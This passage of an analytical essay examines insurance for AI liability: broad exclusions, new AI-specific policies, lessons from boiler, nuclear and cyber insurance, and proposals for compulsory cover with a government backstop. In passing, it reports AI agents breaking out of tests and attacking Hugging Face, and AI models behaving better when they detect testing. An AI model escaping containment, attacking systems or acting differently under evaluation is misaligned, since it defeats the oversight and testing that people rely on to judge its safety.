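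A widely cited table from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, compares 14 AI risks with eight lines of insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations "Excluded". That count overstates how far insurers have withdrawn, because a business needs only one suitable policy for each risk. Injuries caused by defective AI, for example, were still insurable under product and general liability policies.

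Some of the proposed wording is extremely broad. One WR Berkley exclusion applies to any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a hospital could lose cover because a patient's lawyer wrongly blamed its AI scribe. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* quotes Berkley's "absolute" exclusion for directors' and professional liability, which defines AI as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content or decisions. That definition could include an email spam filter. Jones Day, a law firm advising policyholders, notes that courts tend to interpret exclusions narrowly.

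By late 2026 the market was unsettled, partly because AI agents had broken out of tests at several developers, including the one that attacked Hugging Face in July. Verisk was drafting exclusions for AI agents. MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their cyber policies, as Rooprai and Saini (2026) reported in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*. One difficulty was whether an autonomous agent counts as an attacker under wording written for human hackers. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects a new generation of disputes over what the exclusions cover. Marsh's Nick Studer argued against excluding AI when it is just a new form of an old risk, because nobody will be able to separate it from the other causes of a loss. Marsh arranges insurance and would lose business if insurers withdrew, but a court would also have difficulty separating the causes.

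### Policies written for AI

A few insurers, by contrast, now sell cover that explicitly names AI. The table summarises five examples. The first four come from CSIS and the last from Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026).

| Policy | What it covers | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure | An AI system that falls short of an agreed accuracy or error rate | Insurer and client agree on the target for a particular use |
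| AXA XL's add-on to cyber cover | Poisoned training data, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU AI Act | Only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models |
| Armilla | Poor performance, invented or inaccurate output, regulatory violations | Up to $25 million per client |
| AIUC | Losses from AI agents | Up to $50 million per client, certification against AIUC's standard, outside evaluations every quarter |
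| Cowbell | Agents that exceed their authority, expose data or give unsafe output | On sale from January 1, 2027 |

AIUC's terms come closest to independent checking, because a client must pass tests to get insurance and keep passing them. AXA XL's terms exclude the customers who may need help most. For example, a hospital that buys an AI scribe built on another company's model can't get the cover or inspect the model.

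The limits are small compared with the losses the largest developers face. OpenAI has reportedly secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case, mostly or entirely without insurance. Customers can't count on the developer to cover losses that insurance doesn't. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees from the previous 12 months, and other developers offer comparable terms. If an AI scribe's supplier set the same limit, a hospital that paid it $50,000 a year could recover at most $50,000 from it, however badly a patient was hurt.

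Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* argues that test results from the insurers Armilla and AIUC aren't independent data, because they insure the models they evaluate. It adds that the measured rate of invented answers varies with the test questions, the evaluator and the model version, and that nobody has publicly shown how to convert such a rate into an expected cost.

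That objection is weaker if the insurer loses its own money when it rates a model too generously. But Armilla is a managing general agent, which sells and manages policies for other insurers, and those insurers pay the claims. Goldman (2025) reports in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* that AIUC started with $15 million from investors. That is less than a third of one claim at its highest limit, so AIUC presumably also relies on larger insurers to pay. One of those investors was a co-founder of Anthropic. None of this shows that AIUC's tests are lenient, but a client should ask who evaluates the model and who pays if the evaluation is wrong.

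The market is still too small to show whether these tests prevent losses. Insurance Thought Leadership calls the total premium for dedicated AI liability cover "immaterial".

### Boilers, reactors and hackers

In *Outsourcing Regulation*, Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) use several older kinds of insurance, which have longer records, to argue that insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments. A regulator has to set standards, find out who meets them and decide how much to penalise those who don't, and insurers already collect much of the information this requires. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, Ben-Shahar and Logue add that government regulators, unlike insurers, aren't paid for performance.

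In 2022, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz accepted that insurers try to control moral hazard, but thought these efforts mostly reduce the extra risk that insurance itself creates. Suppose that drivers have 10 accidents per 1,000 trips without insurance and 13 with it, and that monitoring by insurers brings the figure down to 11. The insurers have prevented two accidents per 1,000 trips, but the roads are still more dangerous than they would be without insurance.

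Trout cites a study in which American drivers who agreed to let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer. This is strong evidence that monitoring makes people who volunteer for it drive more safely, but it doesn't show that insured drivers are safer than uninsured ones. Another study he cites found strong evidence that car insurance increases moral hazard.

Steam boiler insurance is the classic success story. Boilers often exploded in the nineteenth century, and the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sold inspection and insurance together. Its inspectors looked for corrosion and faulty valves, and the company paid if they missed something. Explosions became much rarer, but manufacturers also adopted better steel and states passed boiler laws, so it's hard to tell how much the insurer contributed. AI models are also harder to inspect than boilers, because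 they can detect that they are being tested and behave better.

Nuclear insurance is better evidence that insurers can judge an unfamiliar danger. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and charges more for the ones it considers riskier. Its ratings correlate with the government regulator's findings and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private. A 1981 study worked out from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation. The latest government-commissioned estimate at the time was once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

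That result is impressive, although a cautious insurer may charge extra for uncertainty, which would make its risk estimate look higher than it was. The result shows that insurers could measure the danger, but not that they reduced it. Their contribution to safety would be hard to separate from that of the government inspectors who were visiting the same plants.

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI, and its record is less encouraging. According to CSIS, Schwarcz and Wolff concluded that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions about security, and enforced their requirements inconsistently. Insurers also helped pay for further attacks by reimbursing ransoms, as Avraham and Porat (2023) describe in *The Dark Side of Insurance*. The business still made money, and Trout points out that insurers kept their losses under control in most years, even though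 they may not have been good at telling clients' risks apart. Insurers can therefore profit from a risky industry for years without making it safer.

*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* is more favourable to cyber insurance, and credits insurers' questionnaires and discounts with improving security at many companies. Some clients surely did improve, but a client can tick a box on a questionnaire without changing anything, and Schwarcz and Wolff's account of weak enforcement suggests that insurers didn't verify many of the answers.

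In these examples, the insurers that reduced risk most clearly tended to specialise in one industry or to be mutuals, which their policyholders own. Even sceptics accept that specialists can reduce risk well. Trout also finds that insurance seems to have reduced catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but had little effect on frequent minor pollution and may have made it worse. This evidence suggests that a specialist covering a few AI developers against disasters would be more useful than a general insurer adding AI to thousands of ordinary policies.

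### When insurers walk away

An exclusion can be a useful warning. Insurers have money at stake and usually want to sell policies, so their refusal to cover a risk gives customers information they won't get from a developer's advertising. An exclusion also removes moral hazard, because a hospital that knows it must pay for its AI scribe's mistakes has a strong reason to check the scribe's work.

The best historical example is the year 2000 problem, when people feared that computers would misread the date. Insurers excluded the resulting losses and pressed their clients to repair their systems. But insurers and clients knew what the fault was and when it would occur, and engineers knew how to fix it. By contrast, a hospital whose policy excludes all generative AI learns only that its insurer doesn't want the risk, not whether the insurer knows of a specific danger or has no data.

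An exclusion that treats every client alike also gives clients no incentive to improve. If a hospital loses cover whether or not a pharmacist confirms each prescription, it no longer has an insurance incentive to employ the pharmacist. The insurer will also learn less from claims. In the drug-name example, the insurer found the fault because three settlements involved the same two drugs. If it had excluded AI, it might have rejected those claims one by one, or never received them, and the hospitals' lawyers would have settled separately and in private.

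Exclusions therefore work better when they are temporary or when policyholders can regain cover. An insurer could exclude the AI scribe by default and restore cover for hospitals that test it and have a person confirm rare drugs. Cover would then depend on these precautions, which is roughly what *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* recommends.

The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries that AI is uninsurable will prove "exaggerated or unwarranted". Insurers were already paying some AI claims under existing policies, and Abraham and Sharkey expect a specialised market to grow as it did for cyber risks. The new insurance products support their argument. But cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and a hospital has to decide this year whether to use the scribe. CSIS is more worried, but its study received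 funding from Fathom, which promotes the licensed verifiers that the study recommends.

### Compulsory cover and a government backstop

A developer that expects to go bankrupt after a disaster has little reason to buy insurance against it. Several people have therefore proposed making insurance compulsory. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants a requirement modelled on the one for nuclear power. LawAI prefers insurers to verifiers chosen by developers because insurers risk their own capital.

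Trout thinks that requiring many companies to buy modest, general AI cover would achieve little, because insurers could exclude the worst risks and wait for claims. He would instead require only the leading developers to insure, for about $2 billion or more, against specific catastrophes such as the failure of critical infrastructure. He would also ban them from using captives, insurance companies that a business owns and that insure only that business, because a developer with a captive would be inspecting itself.

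Private insurers probably wouldn't sell such policies willingly. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to charge 6% to 10% of the limit for cover of a few hundred million dollars, and expects too few sellers above $500 million. At those rates, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. He suggests encouraging developers to form a mutual, and threatening to make insurers create a joint pool if the developers don't.

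A mutual would have access to the best engineers, but its owners would be the companies it was supposed to check. Trout acknowledges that a single insurer for the whole industry might also save money by keeping the industry's usual practice undemanding. Where the law makes a company pay only if it was careless, courts often judge carelessness by that practice. He would reduce the insurer's incentive to keep standards low by making developers liable for the harm they cause even when they weren't careless.

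No private pool could pay for the worst events, so several proposals add a government backstop. Their usual model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which created a federal backstop for nuclear accidents after insurers refused to cover reactors. Today each reactor operator carries its own insurance, the industry shares the next layer of losses, and the government stands behind both. CSIS cites a sketch of an AI version in which private insurance covers about $500 million and the industry funds a pool in the low tens of billions.

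A backstop creates its own moral hazard. As a simplified example, suppose one developer's model has a 1% chance each year of causing $20 billion of damage, and a safeguard costing $30 million a year would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent an average of $100 million of damage a year, so it is worth buying.

Suppose the developer is responsible for the first $500 million in losses from any disaster, five developers share the next $10 billion equally, and the government pays the remaining $9.5 billion.

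| Who would pay after a disaster | Share of the damage | Average yearly saving from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, first layer | $500 million | $2.5 million |
| The developer, its part of the pool | $2 billion | $10 million |
| The other four developers | $8 billion | $40 million |
| The government | $9.5 billion | $47.5 million |

The developer itself saves only $12.5 million, so it won't spend $30 million on the safeguard. But all five developers together save $52.5 million, so the other four have a good reason to insist on it if the pool's rules let them inspect and set conditions. The main attraction of a shared layer is that it gives competitors a financial reason to check one another. This works only if they can see enough of each other's systems, which they may resist.

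If the safeguard cost $60 million, even the five together wouldn't want to pay for it, although it would still prevent $100 million of damage. The government could correct this by charging the developer a premium that fell by $47.5 million when it installed the safeguard. To set that premium, the government would have to judge the risk about as well as a good insurer, and insurers find AI risks hard to judge. The American backstop for terrorism insurance, which Congress created in 2002, is a warning, because CSIS reports criticism that it works as a subsidy and has created moral hazard.

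Refusing to create a backstop wouldn't remove the problem, because developers may expect a rescue anyway. A government that would pay after a disaster is better off saying so beforehand, charging for the promise and requiring inspections. It would also need to define which events it covers. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers spent years in court over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a loss of about $1.4 billion. They settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case.

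An AI backstop could lead to even harder disputes. A nuclear meltdown happens at a single known site, while a faulty model might cause losses at thousands of businesses in dozens of industries. Some of those businesses might have changed the model's settings or ignored its warnings. Before anyone could claim from the backstop, somebody would have to show that all the losses came from the same fault.
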